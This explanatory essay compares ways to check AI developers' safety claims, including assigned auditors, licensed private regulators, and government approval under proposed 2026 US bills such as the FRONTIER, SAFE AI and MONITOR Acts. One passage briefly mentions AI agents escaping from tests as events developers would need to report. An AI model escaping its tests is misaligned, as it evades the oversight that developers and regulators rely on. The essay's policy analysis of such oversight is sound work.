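Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors, but each company will select its own, which was also a weakness of the audits in Gujarat. To reduce this risk, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. They also want standard terms that stop companies from looking for a lenient auditor, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

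The July version of the FRONTIER Act is weaker on assessor independence. It would have the largest developers hire their own assessors from among government-licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs). The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These reports might expose a problem, but an IVO would still have a reason to please the developer that hired it.

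Under a system closer to the Gujarat reform, which cut false passes by about 80%, each large developer would pay into a public fund. A regulator would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee from the fund. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests, and auditors would earn more if the repeat tests confirmed their results.

Some of these checks would be hard to copy for AI. Two teams can run the same hacking test and compare scores, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a model's overall risk is low. A regulator could have both teams write their conclusions separately, then publish any disagreement. Assigning auditors at random also does little if only a few organisations can do the work, because each developer will keep dealing with the same ones. Those auditors may also want other contracts, research access or jobs from the companies they assess.

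### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious use of private companies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). It works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
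3. Every developer must buy regulation from one of them. The private regulator writes detailed rules, monitors the developer and enforces the rules.
4. The government checks the private regulators' results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators will compete to find better and cheaper methods, and update them faster than a legislature could. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs, which would apply one public standard but use their own methods. IVOs would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, because they would assess a company's rules but not write them.

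An earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, had also included IVOs. According to LawAI, it would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that would administer the scheme. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares the IVOs' work to a crash test of the product itself. It stresses that CAISI, not the developer, would set the acceptable level of risk, and that IVOs would report to CAISI at least twice a year.

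Competition could also make regulation worse, because a developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities could choose their rating agencies, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would withdraw a lenient regulator's licence. That works if bad results show up quickly. Suppose the developers under a good private regulator have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a bad one have a 5% chance. After three years, the good regulator would have a 97% chance of a clean record and the bad one an 86% chance. A government that judged them on catastrophes would usually be unable to tell them apart until a catastrophe had happened. It would have to look at more common events, such as failed safeguards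 and agents that escape from tests, so developers would have to report these reliably.

### Government evaluation and approval

Campaign groups have asked Congress to rely less on the companies. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations called for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. According to Stan (2026), Senate negotiators were working that month on a bill that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, allowed the federal government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

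*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three other proposals that were before Congress by early December, none of them yet law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Who assesses the models | What a developer needs before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | To meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
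| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Independent verification organisations | No approval and no binding federal safety standards, though the government could block a dangerous model |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in replacing self-certification. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes one of the sponsors as saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The act's evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it sold them, so they might catch a dangerous agent that customers would never see. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a reason to prevent honest errors, as recalls do for car makers.

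The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If AI models are now improving twice as fast as they used to, as METR estimates for Anthropic's, they would make as much progress in those 18 months as they used to make in three years.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require every AI company to accept independent monitors. His bill would also change what happens when officials are slow or uncertain. A model that needs approval stays off the market until someone decides that it is safe enough, whereas a government that can only issue emergency orders must decide that a model is dangerous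 before taking it off the market.

Any approval system will hold back some safe models. Suppose two of every 100 models are dangerous, and evaluators stop 80% of the dangerous ones but also 5% of the safe ones. They would then stop about five safe models and fewer than two dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if the dangerous model could have caused thousands of deaths and the safe ones were delayed only a few months, but not if the dangerous model would only have given some poor legal advice. This is one reason to require approval only for the most capable systems.

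Government approval can also depend heavily on what the company tells the government, as the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX did. MONITOR's officials would depend on IVOs, which might in turn depend on the developer's documents. The SAFE AI Act proposes evaluators who work inside the company, where they would have more chance to observe things directly but could also grow too close to its staff.

Officials could also use the power to block models for political ends, such as punishing a company that had criticised the government. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has safeguards against this. A provisional order to suspend a model would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Commerce Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

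Companies are trying to influence these laws too. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

### What each design does about false declarations

The designs differ in how well they prevent lying, carelessness and honest error. The ratings below are judgements based on theory and on evidence from other industries. Only the rating for assigned auditors has support from a randomised experiment, and that experiment measured pollution.

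| Design | Lying | Carelessness | Honest error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare attestation | Little effect | Slight effect, because someone has to sign | No effect | Nobody checks |
| Attestation with penalties, whistleblower protection and random checks | Strong effect if the expected fine exceeds the saving | Strong effect | Little effect | Works only for claims specific enough to be false |
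| Audit by a firm the developer chooses | Some effect | Some effect | Some effect, if the auditor uses other methods | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Audit by a firm that someone else assigns and pays | Strong effect | Strong effect | Some effect | There are few qualified auditors |
| Licensed private regulators | Depends on how well the state supervises them | Depends on the same supervision | Strong effect, if competition improves their methods | Developers may choose the most lenient |
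| Government evaluation or approval | Strong effect, if officials see the evidence themselves | Strong effect | Some effect | Delay, lack of expertise and political pressure |

Governments can combine these designs. For example, a developer could sign an attestation that a government-assigned auditor checks, and pay a fine if it is false.

### The case for keeping self-certification

Supporters of self-certification argue that outside checks would slow companies down. An earlier bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have given a new federal office of 50 technical experts up to 90 days to review an advanced model. A developer that released a new model every two months would have its next one ready before the review of the last one was due. A delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors, or leave software vulnerable if the model would have found security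 holes.

The bill included a presumption of approval, and the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* argued that it would do little or no harm to innovation. That seems optimistic if the office used all 90 days every time. Evaluators who follow a model during training could avoid much of the delay, because they would finish most of their work before the company was ready to release the model.

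Cost is a weaker argument for the largest developers than for small ones. Suppose a team of 50 evaluators costs $25 million a year. A company that just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so the team would add less than 1% to that spending. For a company spending a tenth as much, it would add 7.5%, which could put the company at a real disadvantage. A start-up with one hiring tool couldn't reasonably fund such a team, and even a much smaller audit might cost more than the product earns.

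Outside audits can also expose developers' secrets. Every outsider with access to a model's weights is another person a thief could bribe or hack, and a published audit might explain how to get around a safeguard. Staff may also write less frankly about problems if they know an auditor will read their messages. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and to the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator would get the full one.

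The objection that there aren't enough qualified assessors is harder to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) warned that neither certified assessors nor the necessary evaluation methods existed yet, and that Congress might override state laws before they did, leaving no working rules in the meantime. The three bills of late 2026 reduce that risk by leaving stronger state laws in place, but they do not create any assessors.

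The shortage of auditors is a better reason to allow self-certification for hiring tools and credit scores than for frontier models. Thousands of such high-risk systems could need assessment, while frontier audits would cover the models of about five leading developers. Delaying an audit requirement until there are more auditors may not help, since few people will train as auditors while nobody has to hire them. A law could require audits of the largest developers first and of others later, once there are more auditors. Even so, if the largest developers all hire auditors in the same month, they may have to accept whoever is available.

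Finally, a weak audit can give people false confidence. Suppose that 70 of every 100 safety claims are true, and that an auditor catches a third of the 30 false ones. Then 90 claims pass, and 70 of them (78%) are true. If customers used to doubt such claims but now believe nearly all that pass an audit, they may rely on false ones more than before. Gujarat's old audits missed an even larger share of violations, while giving plants official-looking reports.

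The usual reply is that weak audits should be improved rather than abandoned, and the Gujarat reform shows that they can be. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one the United States set up for company accounts after the Enron scandal. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The body could also test auditors by planting faults for them to find. An auditor that missed most of them would lose its accreditation before customers had relied on many of its reports.
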